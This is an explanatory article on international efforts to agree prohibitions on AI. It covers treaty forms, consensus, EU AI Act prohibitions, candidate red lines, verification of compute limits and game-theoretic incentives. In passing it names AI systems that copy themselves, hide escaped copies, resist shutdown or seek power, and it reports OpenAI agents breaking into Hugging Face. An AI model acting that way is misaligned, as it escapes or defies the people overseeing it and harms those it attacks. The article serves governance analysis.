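# International Agreement on AI Red Lines, and How Consensus Weakens Multilateral Texts

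## AI red lines and the kinds of text states can agree

An AI red line is a use or behaviour of artificial intelligence that states agree to prohibit outright, whatever its benefits. On 22 September 2025, campaigners at the UN General Assembly launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urges governments to agree on such prohibitions by the end of 2026. Three organisations ran the campaign: the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a non-profit in Paris; The Future Society, a non-profit that advises governments on AI; and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. The Global Call's launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), listed more than 200 people and 70 organisations as signatories, including ten Nobel laureates, nine former heads of state or ministers, and senior people at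 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The totals have since passed 300 people and 90 organisations. No government signed, because the appeal was addressed to governments.

The signatories wanted red lines that were "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The organisers took enforcement to mean a binding treaty, national regulators that license and audit advanced systems, and an international technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. They gave examples of possible prohibitions, such as AI control of nuclear launches and systems that copy themselves without permission, but did not endorse any of them.

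The organisers' deadline is less than four weeks away, and no such agreement exists. On 21 November 2026 states ended a week of talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons without committing to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Two days later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, as Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported. States have also not taken either of the more modest steps the organisers outlined for 2026, which were a General Assembly resolution welcoming red lines and inviting negotiations, and a joint statement by willing ministers launching treaty talks.

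### What separates a red line from its neighbours

The organisers define red lines as "specific prohibitions" on things "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, distinguishes bans on uses from bans on behaviours. A ban on a use constrains the people who deploy or operate a system, for example by forbidding them to make it pose as a particular person. Under a ban on a behaviour, the developer has to build a system that, for example, never claims to be human, even when a user tells it to.

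Much of what states have agreed on AI so far consists of principles, which set a general aim and let each government decide how far to pursue it. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 states at a summit in Spain on military AI signed a declaration of 20 principles, one of which affirmed human responsibility over AI-powered weapons, according to Asia Financial's *China, US Opt Out of Global Pledge on AI Use*. A government could field almost any weapon and still claim that a human was responsible for it. To turn that principle into a red line, drafters would have to name a weapon, or a way of using one, that is forbidden to all signatories.

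Risk thresholds are more precise, but conditional. At the AI summit in Seoul in 2024, leading companies pledged to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Under this wording, a developer whose model crosses a threshold may continue once it has put adequate safeguards in place, whereas a red line allows no such exception. In practice the two can overlap, because a prohibition on a dangerous capability needs some measured level at which it starts to apply.

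Companies also set their own limits. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to "halt further development" of a model with critical hacking ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. The Global Call's organisers count policies like this as red lines already taking shape, which seems generous, because the commitment is conditional in the same way as the Seoul thresholds and the company can rewrite it. A year after the launch, CeSIA and The Future Society identified the problem more clearly in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), complaining that companies "set, measure, and judge their own limits". Later that month AI executives signed an accord at the White House to "self-police", which Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) described as "morally binding". Courts, regulators and foreign governments cannot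 enforce an obligation of that kind.

### From a chair's summary to a treaty

States can record an agreement in texts of very different weight, which the table lists from weakest to strongest. Only the last is legally binding in the sense used here, meaning that it creates obligations under international law about what states may do.

| Text | Whom it binds | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|
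| Chair's summary: the chair's own account of a meeting | Nobody, since states do not adopt it | Nothing |
| Declaration: a joint statement that governments, and sometimes companies, sign | The signatories, politically but not in law | Criticism and some loss of reputation |
| General Assembly resolution: a decision of the UN's 193 member states | As a rule no state in law; it recommends | Criticism, which critics can base on a text with the UN's name on it |
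| Negotiating mandate: a decision on what a group may produce, by when and under which rules | The negotiating group, in its work | Delegates can refuse to discuss a proposal outside the mandate; a missed deadline usually means a new mandate |
| Treaty, or a protocol added to one | The states that have ratified it | The state must stop and repair the harm; other parties may suspend the treaty after a serious breach; inspections or penalties follow only if the treaty provides for them |

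States sometimes reach an understanding without putting it in writing. The US Treasury secretary told an interviewer that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed, at their meeting in China in November 2026, that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement. Without a text, neither side can cite specific wording to show that the other has broken it.

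Declarations are quick to produce, partly because reluctant governments can stay away. In September 2026, 22 political leaders called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and asked UN members to explore a new institution to set standards. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were missing from the list and that the statement created neither an agency nor a testing regime. France then hosted another declaration, the Paris Call, on 9 November. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reported that six states and ten AI companies signed it. The United States took part in the meeting but did not sign, and neither did China. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French presidency's communiqué included no timetable or sanctions.

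The Paris Call has companies among its signatories, which a treaty ordinarily does not. Treaties bind states, so a treaty prohibition would reach OpenAI or Mistral only through national laws implementing it. Its effect on a developer would depend on which governments joined and how seriously they legislated.

A negotiating mandate obliges no government to change its conduct, but it ranks as the second-strongest text in the table because a treaty usually starts from one and because its wording limits what negotiators can produce. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, recounted that states in Geneva in November tasked their negotiators to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons, after Russia had refused the word "negotiate". An "instrument" could be a treaty or a declaration.

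The legal form of an international text is a poor guide to its content. In 2021 the member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a non-binding recommendation on AI ethics that calls for a ban on social scoring and mass surveillance. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first binding international treaty on AI. It requires its parties to keep AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but lets each of them judge whether any particular use needs a ban. An enforceable red line would need to be as specific as the UNESCO recommendation and legally binding like the convention.

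### How states adopt a text, and how they accept it

How a group makes decisions can matter as much as what most of its members want. In late November 2026, the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, adopted a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. The sponsors opposed the monopolisation of AI by a few states and companies and excluded military uses; Western states objected mainly to the passages on technology sharing, according to a Russian diplomat cited in CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

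The committee decided by majority. The UN does not count abstentions as votes cast, so the sponsors won with 58 percent, although only about four in ten UN members voted yes. They would have lost under a two-thirds rule, which the UN Charter requires for General Assembly decisions on "important questions" such as recommendations on peace and security.

Strict unanimity requires every state to vote yes. Under that rule, any one of the 99 states that voted no or abstained on the Russian draft could have defeated it. Consensus is slightly easier to reach. The chair asks whether anyone objects and, if no one does, declares the text adopted without a vote. The 42 abstaining states could have stayed silent and let the draft through, but any one of the 57 opponents could have blocked it. Consensus is not the same as broad agreement, though people often equate them. A single objection can block a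 text with overwhelming support, and a text that several governments dislike can pass because none of them cares enough to object.

States can adopt the text of a treaty without consensus. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the general rules for making and applying treaties, lets an international conference adopt a text by a vote of two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule.

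Adopting a treaty fixes its wording but does not oblige any state to follow it. Each government then decides whether to sign the treaty and, separately, whether to ratify it, which means formally consenting to its obligations, often after a vote in parliament. The treaty takes effect once a set number of states have ratified it, and only for states that have done so. Ratification can come years after adoption. States adopted a protocol restricting incendiary weapons in 1980, but the United States did not accept it until 2009, with a reservation that preserved its right to use such weapons against some military targets located among civilians. A government can therefore insist on weaker wording in a consensus negotiation, get it, and still never join the treaty.

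### The CCW and the law of armed conflict

That incendiary weapons protocol belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty under which states prohibit or restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The rules are in the convention's protocols, each on a type of weapon, and a state chooses which to accept, with a minimum of two. The CCW has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China and India, and they make decisions by consensus. Since 2014 they have discussed autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. They now negotiate in a Group of Governmental Experts (the "expert group"), whose members speak for their governments.

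The Associated Press observed in its report on the November talks that any deal under the consensus rule is likely to rest on the lowest common denominator. The Global Call's organisers had used the same phrase to promote red lines, arguing that they are feasible because they are the lowest common denominator on which rival states can agree. Both may be right about some dangers, but on autonomous weapons, the parties in Geneva have so far been able to agree only on measures short of a prohibition.

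The CCW is part of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, whose best-known texts are the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their later protocols. IHL already applies to weapons that use AI. The rule of distinction requires fighters to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military advantage, and the rule on precautions requires commanders to take feasible steps to spare civilians. The UN debate on autonomous weapons grew out of these rules. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation told Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that it began in 2013, when a UN human rights expert warned that machines might target civilians automatically and so violate IHL.

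Most of these duties require a judgment about a particular attack, based on its target and the information available at the time. A red line would remove that judgment by banning a weapon, or a way of using it, in advance. IHL allows such bans, and CCW states adopted one in 1995 on lasers designed to blind. Those lasers are fairly easy to describe, but a banned autonomous weapon may be harder to describe because it may differ from a permitted one only in its software.

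## What an AI prohibition must specify, and how compliance could be checked

The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers bars the states that have joined it from using such lasers or transferring them to anyone, but they may still develop and keep them. The ban covers only laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, which the protocol defines measurably as eyesight worse than 20/200 using both eyes, with no prospect of recovery. It exempts blinding as a side effect of a legitimate use of lasers, for example against an enemy's optical equipment. It provides no inspectors or other way of establishing a breach.

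An AI prohibition must specify an actor, an act, an object, a threshold, any exemptions, and what evidence would prove a breach. Drafters can leave any of these vague, and often do to get agreement, but then someone else has to decide what the rule means when a case comes up.

Which act a treaty bans matters more for software than it did for lasers. A ban on development stops the danger earliest, but it also stops researchers who study the danger, and outsiders could check compliance only by looking inside laboratories. A ban on possession is hard to check because a state can delete a program before an inspection and restore it afterwards. Bans on deployment or use don't restrict laboratories, but they allow a government to build the forbidden system, test it and keep it ready.

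### From a slogan to a clause

Most governments could agree to "no AI impersonation of humans" because it leaves nearly everything open, including what impersonation is. A voice cloned to pose as somebody's daughter is a different problem from a call-centre bot that passes for an unnamed human. The Global Call for AI Red Lines addresses the second, giving the example of a ban on systems that deceive users in this way "without disclosing their AI nature". A drafter who follows it will disappoint people whose main worry is cloned voices and faces.

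The prohibition must also specify whom it binds. EU law separates the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it. If the clause binds only providers, a fraudster who strips the disclosure out of a lawful product does not violate it. Binding deployers too would cover the fraudster, along with every bank and shop that runs a chatbot. Because a treaty binds states, the clause would say that "each party shall prohibit any person under its jurisdiction" from engaging in the banned conduct. Adding "or public body" extends the rule to the state's own police and intelligence services, which will make interior ministries that had ignored the talks pay attention to the draft.

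"Developing" would be far too broad a term for the prohibited act. Any system with fluent language or a natural voice can pass as human, so the clause would outlaw most current chatbots. "Putting into service or using" is narrower, but it will lose the support of those who would rather ban the behaviour and have the limit built into the system.

The prohibition could apply to "an AI system that interacts directly with a natural person". AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, breaks similar words in EU law into four conditions: the product is an AI system in the legal sense, its purpose is to interact with people, the communication is direct, and a person is actually at the other end. The word "directly" excludes a letter that a chatbot drafts and a clerk signs. It arguably also excludes fake accounts that post publicly but never reply, which people worried about elections most want to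 stop.

The clause must specify how convincing the deception has to be. If it required an intention to deceive, prosecutors would have to prove what an operator was thinking. The objective threshold "in a way likely to make a reasonable person believe that they are dealing with a human" avoids this. EU law uses a similar test in reverse, requiring providers to tell people that they are dealing with AI unless this is "obvious" to them, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. Both tests are based on a fairly alert adult, so children's organisations may object.

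Adding "unless the person has received clear notice at or before first contact" keeps companion apps and game characters legal. Critics will object that people forget a notice after an hour of conversation.

A prohibition must also specify its exemptions. Police officers pose as children online to catch abusers and may want AI to do the same, and the EU exempts systems that the law authorises for investigating crimes. An exemption for court-authorised investigations would satisfy many police forces but lose the support of some civil liberties groups. Intelligence services will want a broader exemption. A general exemption for national security might persuade several large states to join, but the rule would then no longer cover their foreign influence campaigns.

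Finally, a regulator needs evidence. If operators must keep records of the notices they give, the regulator can place test calls and compare the results with the records. Small firms will dislike the cost, and privacy advocates will ask how long anyone stores the conversations. Put together, the clause reads:

> Each party shall prohibit any person or public body under its jurisdiction from putting into service or using an AI system that interacts directly with a natural person in a way likely to make a reasonable person believe they are dealing with a human, unless the natural person has received clear notice, at or before first contact, that they are dealing with an AI system. This prohibition does not apply to court-authorised criminal investigations. Operators shall keep records showing when and how they gave notice.

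The rule has grown from five words to about eighty, and it is no longer quite a red line, because the same bot becomes lawful once it carries a notice. EU legislators made the same choice when they put their version in Article 50 of the AI Act, which covers transparency, rather than among the prohibitions in Article 5. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The maximum for a banned practice is €35 million or 7 percent, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Even this fairly modest duty needed explaining, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) came out less than two weeks before it took effect.

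### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU AI Act is probably the most detailed set of AI prohibitions now in force. Most of its items prohibit placing a system on the market, putting it into service, or using it. It does not prohibit developing or possessing a banned system, and Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before release from the act, except for tests in real-world conditions. The current wording is in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

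UNESCO's recommendation calls for a ban on social scoring but does little to define it. Article 5 of the EU AI Act defines it as rating people "over a certain period of time" on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It bans the practice only if the score leads to bad treatment that either occurs in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from or is "unjustified or disproportionate" to the behaviour. A bank that cuts a customer's credit after missed payments would normally be outside the ban, while a city that refused someone a library card over the same payments would probably be inside it. In cases between these, someone has to judge whether the treatment is disproportionate. *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment and that the Commission's guidelines on it are not binding.

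Other items have exemptions in their own text. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A system may not predict that someone will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling, so a police force that adds objective facts about the person's conduct can argue that the ban does not apply. The ban on live facial recognition and similar identification in public places has the widest exemptions, which make it closer to a licensing rule than to a prohibition. Police may use these systems where "strictly necessary" to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The ban on building facial recognition databases by "untargeted scraping" has no exemption of its own, but its scope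 depends heavily on the word "untargeted".

The largest exemption, in Article 2, excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" from the whole act. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, which reproduces the act's official reasoning, shows that legislators considered public international law "the more appropriate legal framework" for military uses. They therefore left autonomous weapons to negotiations that have not yet produced a prohibition.

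In July 2026 the European Union amended Article 5 of the AI Act for the first time, adding two bans. One covers systems that make realistic sexual or intimate images of an identifiable person without "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". The other covers child sexual abuse material. Both took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

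This use of AI has fewer defenders than most, yet the drafters still needed several qualifications. A provider breaks the rule if its system is intended to produce such material. It also breaks the rule if users could predictably and repeatedly get such material without altering the system much, and the provider has not built in "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system to produce such material. So an app built to undress people is illegal, while a general image generator that could do the same is legal if its filters are good enough. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), another law firm's analysis, suggests that contract terms alone would probably not meet this standard.

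The new ban is therefore conditional for general image tools, in the same way as the Seoul companies' thresholds. Forbidding the capability instead would have applied to most image models on the market. The ban on child abuse material also exempts people with a lawful reason to generate it, and the EU's explanatory text includes testers who check whether a system complies. Without such an exemption, a company could not lawfully test whether its safeguards worked.

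Early in 2026 Finland warned that new prohibited practices could "complicate and delay the legislative process", in comments that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated among member states. The EU has advantages that a treaty conference usually lacks: it can legislate by majority, its regulators can demand documents, and its courts settle what "adequate" means.

### Seven candidate red lines

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* suggests that drafters define a line by first agreeing on one clearly acceptable case and one clearly unacceptable case, then using further cases to narrow the grey area between them. This works better for self-replication, which involves identifiable events, such as a system copying itself to another machine. "Power-seeking" is much harder to define this way, because a system that gathers more computing power to finish a user's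 task may look the same as one gathering it for its own ends.

Prohibiting something narrower can also help. In a working paper for the Geneva talks, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly". This wording avoids the need to set a limit on autonomy for every kind of weapon. It still leaves hard cases, such as a weapon that attacks vehicles with people inside.

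The table compares seven candidates. Its last column covers the weakest-link problem, in which one actor outside the rule can cause most of the harm the rule is meant to prevent.

| Candidate | Can drafters define it? | Can others see a breach? | What does abstaining cost? | Does one violator defeat the purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI control of nuclear launch | Mostly: a human must decide to launch. AI that only filters warnings or advises is the hard part. | Hardly. The evidence is inside some of the most secret systems a state has. | Little for most nuclear states; more for one that fears a first strike could kill its leaders. | Partly. One machine error could start a war, but each state that abstains removes one source of error. |
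| Weapons that target people | Yes, with the ICRC's wording, apart from cases such as occupied vehicles. | Sometimes, from wreckage or footage. The targeting mode may leave no trace. | Much, for states at war or short of soldiers. | No, but a rival's use puts pressure on those who abstain. |
| Mass surveillance and social scoring | Scoring, yes, with tests like the EU's. "Mass" has no agreed meaning. | Often, from cameras, contracts and people refused services. Secret programmes stay hidden. | Much, for governments that police this way; little for others. | No. The harm falls mainly on people in the violating state. |
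| Undisclosed impersonation | Yes, once drafters settle notice and exemptions. | Case by case, through victims and test calls. Tracing a foreign operator is difficult. | Little for honest firms; more for intelligence services. | Partly. One safe haven can host fraud against the whole world. |
| Self-replication | Fairly well, if the text separates it from backups and ordinary cloud scaling. | In tests, and in network logs if the developer shares them. An escaped copy may hide. | Little for copying; much if the ban also covers self-improvement. | Yes. A single uncontrolled copy could spread across borders. |
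| Help with biological weapons | Partly. The text must separate dangerous help from ordinary biology, perhaps in a secret annex. | Testers can probe a model. Misuse of a privately held copy may leave no record. | Some useful research in medicine and vaccines. | Yes. One freely available model can serve every attacker. |
| Systems that resist shutdown | With difficulty, since it depends on the system and on everything connected to it. | Partly, in tests, if the system behaves the same way outside them. | Little in principle; a great deal if developers need proof before release. | Yes, if that system is powerful enough. |

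No candidate prohibition does well on every criterion. The nuclear red line would require states to give up little and is fairly easy to write, but almost nobody outside a government could check compliance, so it depends on each state's own interest in keeping the promise. Social scoring is more visible, and one state's violation does little damage elsewhere, but a ban would burden the governments most attached to the practice.

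For the last three rows, the effect of a prohibition depends heavily on who has to prove what. The essay on the OECD's site proposes that developers show in advance that their systems will not cross a line, as the operator of a nuclear plant must do. It also concedes that, for many current systems based on language models, "probably they cannot" do so. A strict duty of proof would therefore amount to a ban on deploying many of today's models, and states would weigh it as one. A duty to pass an agreed set of tests would be much less burdensome but would give much less assurance.

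### Checking a rule on large training runs

Research on verifying AI agreements has concentrated on large-scale computing. A typical rule would require safety tests for any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Training at that scale takes large numbers of specialised chips, which draw a lot of electricity and come from very few suppliers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper partly by researchers at the think tank RAND, says the verifier has to confirm both that declared computing was used as its owner reported and that there is no significant undeclared computing.

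A declaration is a state's or company's own list of its data centres, chips and training runs. Inspectors cannot detect violations from a declaration alone, but it gives them specific claims to check. An agreement can also make a false or missing entry itself a breach, so inspectors who find an unlisted data centre do not have to prove what was running there.

One way to check a declared training run is to repeat part of it. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals, along with the code and data. Inspectors take one copy, run the declared steps on a computer that both sides trust, and check whether this produces the next copy. Power meters and other sensors, which can be fitted to existing chips, then show whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did. A data centre that secretly trained a second model would have used more electricity than its declared work required.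 Technical problems remain unsolved, including how to detect code or data designed to fool the partial re-run.

Baker and colleagues also describe devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and security features inside the chips that log their activity. These logs could give the clearest view of what a chip did, provided the inspecting state trusts the chip's manufacturer. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the data centre's connection to the outside world instead of individual chips or servers. The method would supply raw evidence about how a known data centre used its computing power, but it does not address hidden data centres.

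Hidden computing is the weak point in checking compliance. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and examines how well each type of measure would work as violations come to require less computing. It judges that tracking new chips is feasible today, because one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and ASML in the Netherlands alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Existing chips are harder to account for. Satellites reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

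Ten thousand H100s, each performing about 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40 percent of capacity, would complete about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. That is more than three times the 10²⁵ threshold above which the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A state could therefore train a model well above such a threshold in a building that satellites might overlook.

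Paper records help to account for chips. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten used, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the facilities housing only about 15 percent. It looked only for large sites and used public sources, so an intelligence agency should do better. Even so, at least hundreds of thousands of chips have no known owner. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or visual surveillance would reveal clusters of chips hidden on the seabed. It is uncertain whether anyone could build clusters there large enough to train a frontier model.

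### Inspectors, tests and informants

On-site inspection is the most familiar method, with precedents in the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Inspectors must first know where a site is, but they can then count its chips, compare its equipment with a declaration and see whether a supposedly idle data hall is running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as deployable now, though they take a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously. It also cites earlier research that described a much stricter audit, with short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample chips and constant monitoring for deception, as "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

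Once evaluators have the right model, they can test it for dangerous abilities, such as giving practical help with a biological weapon. A positive result is strong evidence, but a negative one is weaker because evaluators may not have found the prompt that gets past the model's safeguards, and an attacker can keep looking after the evaluation ends. Evaluators also need assurance that the developer will deploy the same model they tested. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI evaluation with nuclear arms control, where trained experts can independently check physical measurements against objective standards. Methods for reading a model's internal workings do not yet produce results that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

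An engineer might report violations that instruments miss, such as a secret training run or the prohibited purpose of a system that looks harmless from outside. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work as three separate layers of verification. None of them needs new technology. Whistleblower programmes and interviews work better when many people know about the violation, and worse when those people are loyal or lie well. They can expose a project involving hundreds of engineers more easily than a small military team, especially one in a country that punishes informants severely. Intelligence agencies can act without the other state's consent, but may be unable to show third parties their evidence without revealing how they got it.

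Baker and colleagues estimate that methods relying on people could give some assurance with little preparation, while devices on or near the chips would probably be open to circumvention until research advances. They think that states could "eventually" verify compliance with several independent layers, and that progress depends on investment, pilot programmes and attempts to break the proposed systems. Their summary gives no cost or date for any layer, but it does identify the main expenses. Insecure chips might need replacing, the strongest network devices need redesigned hardware beside the chips, and the sensor method probably needs separate trusted computing clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten add that costs rise as the threshold falls, because more actors become able to break the rule.

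States could act before verification technology is ready if they accepted more intrusion. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argued that physical access to data centres can often substitute for technical tools that do not yet exist. This seems technically right, but the access would expose the trade secrets and military work that governments most want to protect. Koopmanschap and Barten write that, as a last resort, the operator of a monitored site can shut down the whole facility by cutting power to its chips. They assessed only technical feasibility and set aside sovereignty and commercial objections, but a government that refused an inspection would presumably also refuse a shutdown.

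### Why rules on use are usually harder to check

Most of these methods depend on scale. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to thousands of chips running for several months, which covers training frontier models and deploying them to very large numbers of people. Many of the uses in the table need far fewer chips. Monitoring data centres would not reveal a finished model running on a single server to help one person develop a weapon, or targeting software running on a chip inside an autonomous drone.

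Prohibitions based on purpose are also hard to verify, because a police force can use the same cameras and the same model to find a missing child and to follow a journalist. To tell the two uses apart, a verifier would need the search records, which a state is least willing to show when the programme is secret. A verifier checking a training run, by contrast, can often learn something useful from the number of chips and the electricity they used, without reading anything confidential.

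The way an AI system is used can also change quickly. Inspectors might visit an arms depot and confirm that every drone needs an operator's approval before it fires. After they leave, a software update could remove that requirement without changing how the drones look. Restarting a large training run, by contrast, takes months and a lot of equipment, so a second inspection has a fair chance of catching it. When cheating is hard to detect, a state has more to gain from it and more reason to suspect that others are already doing it.

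Some uses are easier to check because the people they harm can notice. The victim of a nudification app may recognise her own face, and somebody who loses a job or a train ticket over a social score knows about the penalty, though not always the reason. Bans on these uses can be enforced through complaints and courts where people are free to use them. Secret military and intelligence uses lead to few such complaints.

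Training rules will also become harder to check. If developers learn to reach a dangerous capability with fewer chips, the computing threshold has to fall, and hidden facilities become harder to find. The amount of computation is only a proxy for danger. Baker and colleagues point out that even if verifiers proved that a model stayed under a computing limit, someone would still have to work out whether that made it safe.

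## What the main states stand to gain or lose from a prohibition

Before accepting a prohibition, a government considers its chance of catching violators, what it would give up, what a rival could gain by cheating, and whether the rival is likely to comply. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is a compact way to combine these factors. In each of the two tables below, two states choose between restraint, which means obeying a red line, and racing, which means building or using the forbidden system. The numbers are invented and represent how much a state values each outcome. The first number in each cell is State A's and the second is State B's.

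### When each state gains by breaking the rule

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If state B restrains itself, state A gets 3 by restraining itself and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining itself and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both restrained themselves. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, used the term for military AI in February 2026, saying that governments want responsible restrictions but fear limiting themselves when their adversaries do not, according to Reuters' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026).

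Companies can face a milder version of the lone abstainer's problem. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American tools were more restricted. Its co-founder Clément Delangue gave this account to the UN Security Council in September, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

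A promise of restraint does not change the payoffs in the table, but a penalty for breaking it can. Suppose others detect a violation with probability p, and detection lowers the violator's payoff by L. If the rival complies, cheating is then worth 4 − pL on average, compared with 3 for complying, so complying is better when pL exceeds 1. If L is 2, for example, p must be above 0.5.

Since no world police force exists, most of L has to come from the other state's response. If B responds to a detected violation by racing for one period, both states get 1 in that period instead of 3, so A loses 2. If B races for two periods, L doubles to 4 and p needs only to exceed 0.25, provided A cares about later periods as much as the present one. This mechanism requires some initial restraint, because two states that are already racing can't threaten each other with a race.

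In the condition pL > 1, the 1 is the gain from cheating (4 minus 3), but some governments think the gain is far larger. President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that whoever wins at superintelligence, his preferred name for AI, is "the group that wins", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. If racing alone were worth 10 instead of 4, pL would have to exceed 7, and with L at 2 even certain detection would not deter cheating. Better inspections will not persuade a government that values winning this highly unless the penalty also grows.

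### When each state prefers restraint if the other restrains

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only difference from the first table is that 3 and 4 have changed places. A now does better by restraining if B restrains, but still does better by racing if B races. This is therefore an assurance game, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable and a state's choice depends on what it expects from the other.

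Let q be the probability A assigns to B restraining itself. Restraint is worth 4q to A, and racing is worth 3q + 1(1 − q), or 1 + 2q. Even with no penalty for racing, restraint is better for A when q is above 0.5.

A non-binding declaration can help here if it makes each side more confident that the other will comply, although a distrusted rival's word may do little to raise that confidence. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same declaration would barely reduce the temptation to cheat, because a state that broke it would face only some criticism.

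### Which red lines fit which table

A ban on AI control of nuclear launches probably comes closest to the second table. Most nuclear states gain little by handing the launch decision to software, and each is safer if the others keep a human in charge.

Even so, states that share an interest may not agree on a text. In November 2025 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and security, adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. It asked nuclear-armed states to ensure that humans keep ultimate control over their nuclear weapons. Klare (2025) reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States and Russia opposed it.

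A ban on helping people make biological weapons also looks like an assurance problem for any government that has no biological weapons programme. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave this ban as his example when he proposed "narrow agreements that all countries can support" to the Security Council on 23 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). If one violator can defeat the ban's purpose, q is the chance that every relevant state complies, which falls as the number of states grows. If ten states each comply independently with probability 0.95, q is about 0.60. With twenty states it is about 0.36, which is below the threshold in the table.

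Weapons that target people fit the first table. An army whose drones can attack without a radio link has an advantage over an enemy whose drones need one, and it keeps much of that advantage even if the enemy catches up. For undisclosed impersonation, the incentives differ between firms and intelligence services. Honest firms lose little by giving notice if their competitors do the same. An intelligence service gains most from deceiving foreigners who have learned to expect a notice.

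Mass surveillance and social scoring don't fit either table well. A government that wants to watch its own citizens gains from doing so regardless of what other governments do, so neither assurances nor a rival's restraint would change its mind.

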